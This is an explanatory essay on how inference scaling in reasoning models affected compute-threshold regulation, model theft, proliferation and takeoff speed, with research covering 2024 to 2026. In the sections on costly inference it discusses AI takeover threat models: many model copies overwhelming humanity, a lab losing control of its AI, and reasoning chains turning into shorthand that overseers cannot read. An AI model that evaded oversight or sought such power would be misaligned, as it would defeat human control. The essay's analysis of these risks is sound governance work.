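# What inference scaling meant for AI governance: thresholds, weights, proliferation and takeoff, 2024–2026

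## How reasoning models changed where computing power is spent

Inference scaling means making an AI model perform better by using more computing power ("compute") each time it handles a task. Until 2024, developers and governments focused mostly on the compute used to make a model, not the compute used to run it. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach o1 to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The more compute o1 used on a question, the better it did.

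This shift mattered for AI governance because governments had begun to write rules that identify powerful models by their training compute. If someone can make up for a model's modest training by using more compute when running it, regulators may end up watching the wrong models. Other arguments also relied on the old pattern of compute spending, including estimates of the harm a thief could do with a stolen model and forecasts of how suddenly the first human-level AI would change the economy.

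### Pre-training, post-training, deployment

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the developer has a neural network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve the predictions. In post-training, human raters or other models score the model's answers, or the model attempts problems with checkable solutions, and the developer reinforces whatever scored well. After deployment, people send the model questions through a chat window or a programming interface. Running the model to answer them is called inference, and every token of every answer requires another pass through the weights.

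Training compute is all the computing power used to make a model, in both pre-training and post-training. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic calculation on a chip. Before o1, pre-training accounted for most training compute.

Policymakers chose training compute as their measure because performance followed it so closely. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, attributes most of the recent progress in AI to growth in training compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative later explained how regulators used this pattern. Worrying capabilities would probably appear first in the most capable models, which were also the ones trained with the most compute, so a compute threshold could identify the few systems that needed scrutiny and leave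 the rest of the industry alone. Compute is also easier to track than data or algorithms because AI chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain (Sastry and Heim, 2024).

Training compute thresholds were meant only as a first filter. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, described them as a trigger for further evaluation and said that developers' duties should depend on more than the FLOP count. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a since-rescinded US executive order set one at 10²⁶.

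Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, identified two underlying assumptions in *An Extraordinary Alien*, which he published the week after o1 came out. The first was that the only significant way to make a model more capable was to make it bigger. The second was that training compute determines what a model can do. Ball thought o1 had refuted the first and complicated the second.

Pre-training looked less dependable by the end of 2024. In November, press reports citing unnamed employees of leading developers said that attempts to go well beyond the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had brought only modest gains. Ord suspected that a shortage of high-quality text was the cause. The reports were thin evidence that the era of scaling up pre-training was over, and not everyone concluded that it was. Lennart Heim, one of the main proponents of compute thresholds, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics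 in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the new way of scaling coexists with the old one, and that larger models tend to be better at step-by-step reasoning.

### The two o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, charted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. Accuracy rose steadily both with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used during the test.

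The left-hand axis measures compute spent on reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, so neither chart shows the effect of a larger pre-training run. OpenAI also put no numbers on the horizontal axes, so readers cannot tell whether the climb took ten times or ten thousand times more compute.

Both axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute. A straight line on such a chart corresponds to

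score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where a is a starting level and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase buys. Going from 10 units of compute to 100 adds b points, and adding the next b points takes 1,000 units. Ord went through the consequences in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). People are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential growth in something they want. Here the thing growing exponentially is the bill.

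OpenAI's own scores give a sense of how much more computing power o1 needed to reach higher accuracy. GPT-4o, the company's ordinary model at the time, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Using 64 times the compute raised the score by nine points, and roughly another sixteenfold increase raised it by ten more, though the second step is not a clean comparison because the method of choosing an answer also changed. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, needed 70 hours to test o1 on 400 of them, or about ten minutes a puzzle. GPT-4o took 30 minutes, or four to five seconds a puzzle.

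The straight line on OpenAI's o1 chart, which uses a logarithmic axis, is less impressive than it looks, because brute force produces nearly straight lines too. Ord compared the chart with *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 experiment that ran a language model up to thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best answer. Its results were nearly straight at least between about 20% and 80% of a benchmark, beyond which the curve has to flatten because no score passes 100%. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but he could not establish it from what OpenAI had published. A steeper slope or a higher plateau than brute force reaches would have shown it, but OpenAI did not plot that comparison.

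### A rate of exchange between training and inference

Since the o1 charts leave pre-training out, they cannot tell anyone how much pre-training a given amount of inference replaces. For that Ord went back to older work. In February 2025 Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offered a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

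One rule converts extra inference into the amount of pre-training that would give the same performance. Multiplying inference by ten is worth about five times more pre-training, or 0.7 of an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). In Ord's example, a model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and a user spends 10,000 times the normal inference on a task. Those four orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.8 of pre-training, so the model should perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸, or roughly 10²⁷, FLOP.

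One of the two studies behind the 0.7 is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), for which Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Because the size of the search can change after training, Jones could vary it from 1 position to 512 and look for combinations of training and search that played equally well. With ten times the training compute, a model needed only about one fifteenth of the search to play at the same strength. Fifteenfold is 1.18 orders of magnitude, so the coefficient is 1/1.18, or about 0.85.

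The ease of this swap surprised Jones, who suggested it was because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up. Jones also found that the strength of any one trained player follows an S-curve and flattens as the search grows.

The other study, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), is broader. Written for the research institute Epoch AI, it examines five techniques, including Jones's kind of search and sampling many answers to keep the best. It concludes that the tradeoff depends on the task. The table gives the study's ranges in orders of magnitude, and the last column is the training compute saved divided by the inference compute added.

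| Kind of task | Inference added | Training saved | Implied coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 1–2 | about 1 | 0.5–1 |
| Sequential reasoning, or work that splits into easier parts | 2–3 | about 2 | 0.7–1 |
| Answers that are cheap to check, with many cheap attempts in parallel | 5–6 | 3–4 | 0.5–0.8 |

So 0.7 is a fair middle value, but the trade has a limit in each row. In the first two rows it ends after two or three orders of magnitude of extra inference, and Ord's example uses four. Only the third row extends that far, and Villalobos and Atkinson had seen it only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs. OpenAI's announcement includes a coding example. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem. With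 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, which would have won a gold medal.

Villalobos and Atkinson listed chain of thought, the step-by-step writing that o1 scaled up, among their techniques, but they had no figure for it. The coefficient that people later applied to reasoning models came from a board game and from earlier language models.

Ord was aware of much of this. He warned against leaning on such formulas and noted that many techniques hit plateaus that more inference cannot overcome. In the October 2025 revision he removed the formula and wrote that ten times the inference can be worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training, often with a plateau after a few orders of magnitude. This is the same range as before, since threefold is about half an order of magnitude, but it now appears together with its limit. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba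 Portilla (2026) equated one order of magnitude of training with about 1.4 of inference, so one order of magnitude of inference is again worth about 0.7 of training. However, the token counts behind the 1.4 figure (1.6 million against 111,300) differ by only about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

### What a model costs over its lifetime

Equal gains in performance can come with very different bills. In an appendix to the February essay Ord added up all the compute a model uses from the start of training to the end of its service:

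C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI

- C is the total compute over the model's lifetime.
- N is the number of parameters, which is to say the number of weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the pre-training data.
- C(post-training) is whatever the developer spends on post-training.
- d is the number of times people use the model, for instance the number of questions they ask it.
- I is the number of tokens the model generates each time.

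Each token, in training or in use, has to pass through all N of a model's parameters once. Pre-training on D tokens therefore takes ND units of compute, and deployment takes dNI, where d is the number of answers and I is the number of tokens per answer. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord used the rough values N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. Pre-training then takes 10¹² × 10¹³ = 10²⁵ units and one answer takes 10¹² × 10³ = 10¹⁵, so deployment overtakes pre-training after 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion, answers.

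Ten billion answers is about 27 million a day for a year. As Ord understood it, commercial frontier models usually pass this mark, and Villalobos and Atkinson had likewise found that lifetime inference often far exceeds training. The formula leaves out constants, but including them changes little. With Villalobos and Atkinson's values of 6ND for training and 2N for each generated token, the crossover rises to about thirty billion answers.

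N cancels out, so the two costs are equal when dI = D, that is, when the model has generated as many tokens as it processed in pre-training. If a reasoning model generates 100,000 tokens per answer where its predecessor generated 1,000, the costs become equal after a hundred million answers instead of ten billion.

The formula also implies that inference scaling is an inefficient use of compute for products that answer millions of routine questions. The standard way to use a training budget efficiently is to enlarge N and D together, so a tenfold larger run means roughly three times the parameters and three times the data. The extra data adds nothing to the compute needed for deployment, but the extra parameters roughly triple the compute needed for every answer. For a heavily used product, where deployment takes nearly all the compute, ten times the pre-training therefore roughly triples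 the total. Ten times the inference on every answer raises the total nearly tenfold, and on Ord's coefficient a developer would need about 27 times the inference to match the gain from the larger training run.

Inference scaling uses compute very efficiently for a single hard question. If a model had only one question to answer, it could generate trillions of tokens, as many as it read in pre-training, without greatly increasing the total compute used over its lifetime. Users can also choose how much compute to use for each question, such as a thousand times the usual amount for a difficult proof and no extra for a recipe, whereas a larger pre-training run increases the compute needed for every answer.

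### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Ord did not break down one term in his formula, the cost of post-training, which used to be small. In October 2025 he cited a report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training it. Most of this kind of reinforcement learning is inference. The model generates long attempts at huge numbers of problems, and the developer then uses the successful attempts to adjust the weights, which takes comparatively little compute.

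Ord named two uses of inference compute. Inference-at-deployment is extra compute used to serve a user's request. Inference-during-training is extra compute that a developer uses internally to get better outputs from a model, so that it can train models on those outputs.

When a user has o1 spend ten minutes on a puzzle, the compute improves only that answer, and the user pays as much again for the next puzzle. If OpenAI instead has a model solve a million puzzles and trains its successor on the solutions, the company pays once and the improvement ends up in the weights. Every later user gets that improvement at the ordinary price per token, and anyone who steals the weights gets it too.

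AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, shows how far the second route can go. It began with an untrained network. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, using a search that called the network thousands of times per move, which made them play far better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the program with its search had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. The inference used in training had also made the network itself stronger, and the final version rated 3,055 with no search at all, about the level of a human professional.

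Whether language models could improve by the same process was an open question in early 2025. Ord gave several reasons why they might not, for example that the process could level off early or require ever larger networks. He noted in October that no developer had visibly made it work. Go also has a clear winner at the end of each game. Mathematics and programming can have a similarly clear measure of success, but most other subjects cannot. The milder version, in which a reasoning model produces good training data for the next model, depends on far fewer conditions. Commentators already suspected that OpenAI had built o3, o1's successor, this way, though OpenAI had not said so.

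Computing power spent on inference can also contribute to training. In a comment under *Scaling inference*, an early post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd, the writer Gwern argued that every problem o1 solves becomes a data point for training o3, once the dead ends are trimmed from its reasoning. Gwern thought this was much of the point of building o1, and expressed mild surprise that OpenAI had released its most expensive version instead of putting the compute into training. On that view, the costly reasoning that outsiders saw in late 2024 was a temporary stage on the way to cheaper and stronger models. If Gwern is right, most conclusions that depend on deployment staying expensive will hold only for a time.

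### The first analyses

- **September 2024.** In *An Extraordinary Alien*, Ball predicted that thresholds based on training compute would probably fail.
- **September 2024.** *Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that anyone with enough compute might soon give downloadable models o1's kind of reasoning.
- **19 September 2024.** The newsletter of CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected developers to face heavy continuous spending on inference on top of their investment in training.
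- **January 2025.** Kidd argued that very costly inference would limit how widely anyone could deploy the first human-level systems, and Gwern replied with the case for inference-during-training.
- **21 January 2025.** Ord published his reading of the o1 and o3 charts with Forethought.
- **February 2025.** Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* brought the rule of thumb, the cost formula and the two kinds of inference together, and went through what each kind would mean for governance.

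## The view that inference scaling undoes regulation based on training compute

Within a week of o1's release, Dean Ball concluded that it had ended the first era of AI policy. As he described it in *An Extraordinary Alien*, nearly every AI law and bill followed the same plan. To avoid burdening start-ups, legislators aimed light rules at "frontier" models, which cost so much to build that only large companies would have to comply, and they used training compute to decide which models qualified. Ball thought o1 had upset the two assumptions about size and training compute behind this plan, and he expected almost none of the proposed rules to do what their drafters wanted.

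### Was o1 below the thresholds?

Ball's evidence was his suspicion that neither of the models OpenAI had just released, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, had used enough training compute to cross the thresholds in the US executive order (10²⁶ FLOP), the EU's AI Act (10²⁵) or SB 1047 (10²⁶), a California bill that the governor vetoed a few weeks later. He acknowledged that regulators might reach o1 anyway. The EU can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and OpenAI had already given the US AI Safety Institute early access.

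OpenAI disclosed little about how it made the models, so outsiders have to estimate their training compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold, and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵. It gives no figure for o1, but thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. On these estimates, o1 was over the EU threshold before its reinforcement learning started, and so was o1-preview, a snapshot of o1 from earlier in its training.

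The GPT-4o figure is a rough estimate. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI fits a curve relating benchmark scores to training compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the other model's compute from its scores. In a trial on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of up to that size in either direction would put GPT-4o's training compute between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 8.4 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold and below the American one. But the 90% interval for the error extended to a factor of five, and if the figure were four times too high, GPT-4o would fall just under the EU threshold.

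So Ball was probably wrong about the EU threshold and right about 10²⁶. But being right about 10²⁶ matters little, because in September 2024 every known model was under that line, whether or not it could reason. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

Ball's better example is o1-mini. Epoch AI thinks its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, given its small size, but on the AIME it beat GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest of Meta's Llama models, all of which Epoch AI places between 3.6 and 3.8 × 10²⁵. Ranking the four by training compute therefore gives the wrong order for mathematics. The ranking works better for everyday use, since Ball reported that both o1 models did notably worse than GPT-4o on many standard prompts. Ball also thought o1-mini might be a distillation of o1, meaning it was trained on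 the larger model's outputs. In that case, some of its skill came from a model that was probably above the EU threshold.

Epoch AI does not apply its curve to reasoning models, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. This is a practical case of what Ball described, because a regulator cannot work out a reasoning model's training compute from its scores alone.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the opposing case that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. GPT-5 was later an exception. OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, which treats the drop as probably temporary.

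### Surveillance or small firms

Ball thought it possible that a successor to o1-mini could write dangerous code even if it was trained with less compute than any threshold that had been proposed. He saw no good way for lawmakers to respond.

Ball argued that to police inference, a government would have to monitor all use of language models, or make developers and cloud companies do it. Even setting privacy aside, he expected this to push people towards computing infrastructure beyond the state's reach, so governments would know less about how people use AI.

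Or they could regulate many more models, but the burden would then fall on the small firms that legislators had wanted to spare. Ball had held a version of this objection since before o1, and he set it out a few weeks later in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Compute gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold covers more of the industry over time, and lawmakers have to keep raising it to protect start-ups. But developers also learn to get more out of each FLOP. Eighteen months after the release of GPT-4, which Ball put at 1.8 trillion parameters, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. A threshold raised to protect start-ups will therefore miss small models that have the abilities lawmakers once worried about in large ones.

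Published figures support the first half of that objection. Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 such models by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Ball's dilemma is weaker than he made it sound, at least for o1 itself. OpenAI, which made o1-mini, is a large firm, so a rule could cover the model by covering its maker. Some later proposals do this by using company size as the trigger. The dilemma becomes serious once small firms can build such models too, which Ball expected because researchers around the world would work out OpenAI's method. He preferred to regulate what people do with AI rather than the models, and to make society more robust through technical standards, liability law and defences against deepfakes.

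### How far inference can lift a small model

Critics had noticed the gap in the rules before o1. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Much of her essay is about small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

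Hooker also listed ways to improve a model that add little or nothing to its training FLOP. A user can sample many answers and keep the best, have the model write out its reasoning, connect it to a search tool, or paste whole books into its prompt. She cited an estimate that a subset of these "inference-time compute" techniques brings gains of 5 to 20 times. She also pointed out that companies often chain several models together. Each model might fall below the threshold while the whole system exceeds it, and no government had said whether its rule measured the individual models or the system.

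Some of Hooker's complaints have nothing to do with inference. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The US order's separate threshold for biological models, 10²³, also looked arbitrary, because one model had already exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming any more dangerous than earlier ones. The case against thresholds was already broad when o1 was released, and OpenAI's chart added evidence that a user could keep getting better answers by spending more on inference, well beyond the one-off gains Hooker had listed.

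Neither Hooker nor Ball worked out how much inference it would take to carry a model over a particular threshold. Ord's rule of thumb, that each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pre-training, can be used to estimate this. The model in his example was trained on 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. With 10,000 times the usual inference, it performs like a model trained on roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, well over both thresholds, with no further training.

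It also takes less than 10,000 times the inference to get over them:

- To match a 10²⁵ model, the user must make up one order of magnitude of training. That takes 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 orders of inference, or about 27 times the usual amount.
- To match a 10²⁶ model, the user must make up two. That takes 2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.9 orders, or about 720 times the usual amount.

The result depends heavily on the 0.7. Ord gave a range of 0.5 to 1, and at the ends of that range his model finishes at 10²⁶ or 10²⁸. The result depends even more on the task. On most language tasks, the limit of about one order of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson found would take Ord's model only as far as the EU threshold. Only code and formal proofs, where answers are easy to check, would let it go well past that. Thresholds are weakest for this category, which includes Ball's hypothetical dangerous coder but mostly excludes models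 that give general advice.

Ord named the plateau as the main limit on his argument, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. He thought developers were quickly raising the point at which extra inference stops helping. His evidence was o3, which OpenAI had shown using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC Prize's puzzles. But o3 and o1-mini are different models with different training, so the comparison cannot show what 10,000 times the inference does for a single model with fixed weights, as in his example. He also suggested that deep research, an OpenAI product based on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained on 10²⁶ FLOP while falling below that threshold itself. This was a guess, because OpenAI had not published the model's training compute.

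### Objects and uses

Lawmakers could count inference compute towards the threshold, but Ord objected that this would make it a different sort of rule. Existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects. A developer knows a model's training compute when training ends, and the figure stays the same whoever uses the model, whereas inference compute varies from one use to the next. Under a combined threshold of 10²⁶, Ord's 10²⁴ model would be exempt when someone asks it for a recipe and covered when someone else spends 1,000 times the usual inference on a proof. Nobody could say at release whether the model was covered. The law would also have to decide who must comply, and a developer that has published its weights cannot see how much inference people are using.

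Ord considered a revised rule that would still apply to models themselves. It would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, whose post-training lets it make good use of heavy inference. He was lukewarm about it because it is more complicated and gives up the clear cutoff that made thresholds attractive. Someone would have to judge how much a given round of post-training helps.

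*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examined what counting inference directly would require. Caputo suggested that cloud companies could report when the inference compute spent on a model passes some threshold above its training compute, unless the user is a trusted party. He acknowledged that this would be more intrusive than counting training runs, because someone would have to find out what the compute was for. He also worried that dangerous uses might use too little compute to stand out.

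Ord's rough numbers suggest that this worry was justified. An ordinary answer from a GPT-4-class model takes about 10¹⁵ units of compute. An answer with 10,000 times the usual inference takes about 10¹⁹, which is one hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁴ used to train the model in his example. A popular chatbot, however, passes its own training compute by answering routine questions. Cloud companies reporting under Caputo's proposal would therefore report the chatbot but miss a user running 10,000 times the usual inference on one question. To find that user, they would have to examine individual requests, which is the surveillance Ball warned about.

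Inference-during-training causes a different problem. Ord read the EU's AI Act as placing a model over the threshold because of that compute, but requiring oversight only when a company deploys the model, and only inside the EU. On this reading, a company could make its best model far stronger and keep it in-house without outsiders knowing. The reading is open to dispute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research which found that the Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, though how those duties would apply to inference has not been worked out.

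### When more companies can reach the frontier

Caputo's main concern was that regulators would lose two advantages, legibility and efficiency, if pre-training stopped being the route to better models. Pre-training was legible because it needed huge, traceable quantities of chips and energy, from which developers and regulators could roughly predict how capable the model would be. Regulating it was efficient because a few rich companies did the pre-training, so governments could regulate them and leave users alone.

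He used "pretraining frontier" to mean the best performance that current resources allow by scaling up pre-training alone. If that frontier stops moving, other companies catch up with it. The leaders no longer need ever more chips for pre-training, so chips become cheaper and easier to get. Researchers also leave to start rival firms. Regulators then face many more companies, each trying a different way to get further, and can no longer tell in advance which of them will succeed.

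This matters even for a law with a flexible definition. Under Article 51 of the EU's Act, a model counts as a systemic risk if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. The 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption, so a defender of the Act can say that it survives inference scaling because the Commission can designate any model it likes. Caputo replied that this works only while the Commission knows whom to watch. With a handful of leading companies, it can look at each new release from OpenAI and decide. With dozens, the EU's AI Office would not have the staff and would rely mostly on the threshold, the only clear cutoff. He thought the threshold's wording, "cumulative compute used for training", would have to be read very loosely to capture what makes a reasoning model capable. The Act also covers "models", but the risk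 may increasingly lie in systems and agents built from them.

Caputo acknowledged that his argument is conditional. The existing rules would keep working if developers found a way past the shortage of data or if AI progress stalled. Inference could also become a bottleneck that favours the largest companies, which would keep the industry concentrated. The evidence that the field is becoming crowded is mixed. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from a dozen developers, including Huawei, Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. But those developers got onto the list by using a lot of training compute, so a threshold would have covered them.

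By September 2026 the wording still had this gap. Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code for frontier AI, and described all three as "silent" on inference. Ansari also went further than Ball, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". But Ansari would keep the thresholds as a pre-screen to identify models that deserve a closer look, the role Heim had proposed for them before o1 existed.

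## The view that costly inference makes powerful AI easier to govern

Ball and Ord worried that a user with enough chips could make a modest model as capable as one above a training threshold. Other writers, and Ord himself elsewhere in the same essay, were partly reassured by how much those chips would cost.

If a developer gets a new capability mainly by letting its model think for longer, every answer needs more compute, so the developer's chips can run fewer copies than if the capability had come from pre-training. Someone who steals or downloads the weights must find the same compute for every answer. Large-scale use requires many chips, in facilities big enough for a government to find. A government would then have more time to react to a new model and fewer people to watch. Ryan Kidd and Ord both argued that costly inference would limit the number of copies and hold back thieves. The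 claim about facilities has much less support.

### Kidd's case

Kidd, the AI safety researcher whose January 2025 post prompted Gwern's comment about training data, began with a scenario from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that whoever builds the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In his scenario, those copies could defeat humanity through speed and coordination even if none was cleverer than a person. Kidd calls this danger a deployment overhang, meaning a stock of chips that can run a new model on a huge scale as soon as it is ready.

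o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 for each of ARC Prize's puzzles, and Kidd expected frontier models to cost roughly 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed. A thousandfold increase would cut Karnofsky's several hundred million copies to several hundred thousand. That is still far more workers than any AI company employs, but it is no longer the population of a large country. Kidd worried less about AI that overwhelms people by speed or numbers, and slightly more about AI that simply thinks better than they do.

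Kidd applied the same reasoning to theft. A terrorist group that stole a frontier model would struggle to find the money or hardware to get much output from it. At o3's price per puzzle, $300,000 buys a hundred answers. If a state stole the model, a country with more chips and electricity could still outcompete that state. But Kidd expected smaller reasoning models to be easier to steal.

Kidd expected fewer parties to be able to run a future reasoning model at full strength than could have run an equally capable model built by pre-training. He was therefore less concerned about the unilateralist's curse, which arises when many parties can each take a dangerous step alone and only one has to misjudge the risk. If each party independently has a 1% chance of doing something disastrous, the chance that at least one does is 63% with a hundred parties and just under 10% with ten.

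Kidd concluded that inference scaling was weakly good for safety, partly because a reasoning model writes out some of its thinking in words that people can check. He had also expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to reward sound steps and not just right answers, which he considered a safer way to train. He dropped this reason after a comment by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, because he no longer believed it was straightforwardly true, and he came to see additional reinforcement learning as bad news. Another commenter pointed out that high costs could make the reasoning harder to read, because a developer that pays for every token has a reason to shorten the chain of thought, and the model may learn a shorthand that no overseer can follow.

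### Objections to Kidd

Gwern objected that a high deployment cost is a reason not to deploy at all. A developer whose model costs 1,000 times too much to serve can keep it in-house and train the next model on its outputs. Soon it would have a better model at 100 times the old cost, then 10 times, then less than the old cost, and outsiders might never see the expensive versions. Gwern also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that o3-mini would beat o1 on many coding tasks at a massive cost reduction. If Gwern is right, the public would get no warning period in which powerful AI is available but few can afford it, because the first model released would already be cheap.

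Several people replied that Gwern's cycle needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Nobody knows the right answer to a counterfactual question in history, and testing an answer in a biology laboratory can take months. One commenter suggested scoring a book summary by how well a model can reconstruct the book from it, so more tasks could become checkable. But this limit on Gwern's argument does little to support Kidd's, because checkable tasks are also the ones where extra inference helps most. The capabilities a developer can reach with extra inference are therefore often ones it can later train into the weights and sell cheaply.

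Another commenter accepted that costly inference might keep a powerful model out of terrorists' hands, but had always worried more about a leading lab losing control of its own AI. A lab that moved its chips from development to inference could still run many very fast copies of it. Kidd's argument therefore applies better to misuse by outsiders than to accidents at the companies with the most compute.

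One commenter thought the expense might be temporary waste. o3 wrote the equivalent of several novels to solve fairly simple puzzles, and the commenter guessed that a person thinking aloud would need well under 0.1% as many tokens. A model that concise would eliminate the whole factor of 1,000 on which Kidd's argument relied.

Kidd's terrorist also may not need many answers. A hundred might be enough to plan one attack, though they would be useless for running a business. In his October 2025 revision, Ord made an exception for people who want high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling makes this easier for them because it brings more models up to the level they need.

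### Previewing the next model

Costly inference might also give developers advance warning of dangerous abilities. Developers usually test for these after training a model, when it already has them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* ("COT" is short for chain of thought) proposed that they instead take the previous model, already tested and made safe, give it 100 times the inference planned for its successor, and ask it to design a biological weapon without building one. If it fails, the successor should fail too at ordinary levels of inference. Training would then no longer introduce many untested dangers at once.

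One critic replied that no amount of inference would enable GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to solve AIME problems. The proposer answered that GPT-2 had never learned to use a chain of thought, and that the question was empirical. Another critic compared the model to a person who has failed to solve a problem for 20 years and is unlikely to solve it in 40. Others asked how anyone could safely test whether a model was able to take over the world. But one participant came to agree that, all else equal, inference scaling makes development safer.

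The proposed test is also too small by Ord's rule of thumb, which implies that matching a successor trained with 100 times the compute takes about 720 times the inference.

A bigger problem is that the proposer's example may not fit the argument. Extra inference helps when an answer is easier to check than to produce, and the proposer assumed this is true of weapon designs. If checking a design takes months in a laboratory, as in the objection to Gwern, extra inference may add little. The old model could then fail the test however long it ran, and a successor that had learned more biology could pass. The preview is most reliable for hacking and other software tasks, where a computer can check each attempt.

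### Time to prepare

Ord thought costly inference could also weaken a feedback loop. If the first human-level systems cost much less than human workers, their owner could use the profits to rent more chips, run more copies and earn still more. Each tenfold increase in inference at deployment could raise the running cost by up to ten times, leaving less profit to reinvest. Ord thought there might be a period in which human-level systems exist but cost more than the people they could replace. During that period, safety researchers could study the systems and governments could see them demonstrated before they transformed the economy.

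Ord described what that period would make possible but did not address what companies would do with it. A commenter on the LessWrong post expected an AI company to use its first very clever system for the company's own research. A system too expensive to replace an accountant could still be worth running if it speeds up the design of a cheaper successor.

Ord also expected costly inference to make stolen weights and open-weight models matter less, though by October he had softened this to "somewhat".

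### Richer users and smaller firms

If users pay for capability by the answer, those with more money can buy better answers. Ord noted that until o1, everyone could get the same quality of AI assistance for about a dollar a day. He compared this to Coca-Cola, which Andy Warhol had said was the same for the president as for everybody else. OpenAI then began charging ten times as much for access to the version that uses the most inference, and Ord concluded that this equality had ended.

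How much better the expensive answers are depends on the task. Ord expected large gains on tasks with checkable answers. He also expected them on tasks that take people a long time, because tasks that benefit from weeks of human thought probably benefit from more machine thought too. The advantage would then go to well-funded laboratories, software companies and intelligence agencies more than to rich individuals with everyday questions.

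Kidd's argument depends on this inequality. A price that keeps a reckless group from misusing a model at full strength also keeps a university, a poor country's government or an independent safety tester from running it that way, so fewer people could check the owner's claims about the model.

The other side effect Ord described concerns the shape of the industry. Language models have been much like software, expensive to develop but cheap to serve to each extra user. If a company spends $1 billion on a model and $10 a year on serving each user, its cost per user is $110 with 10 million users and $20 with 100 million. The larger company can charge prices that would bankrupt the smaller one, so the industry tends towards a handful of firms. If heavy inference raises the cost of serving each user to $1,000, the total costs per user become $1,100 and $1,010, and the larger company's advantage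 shrinks to about 8%. Ord thought this might leave more room for smaller companies.

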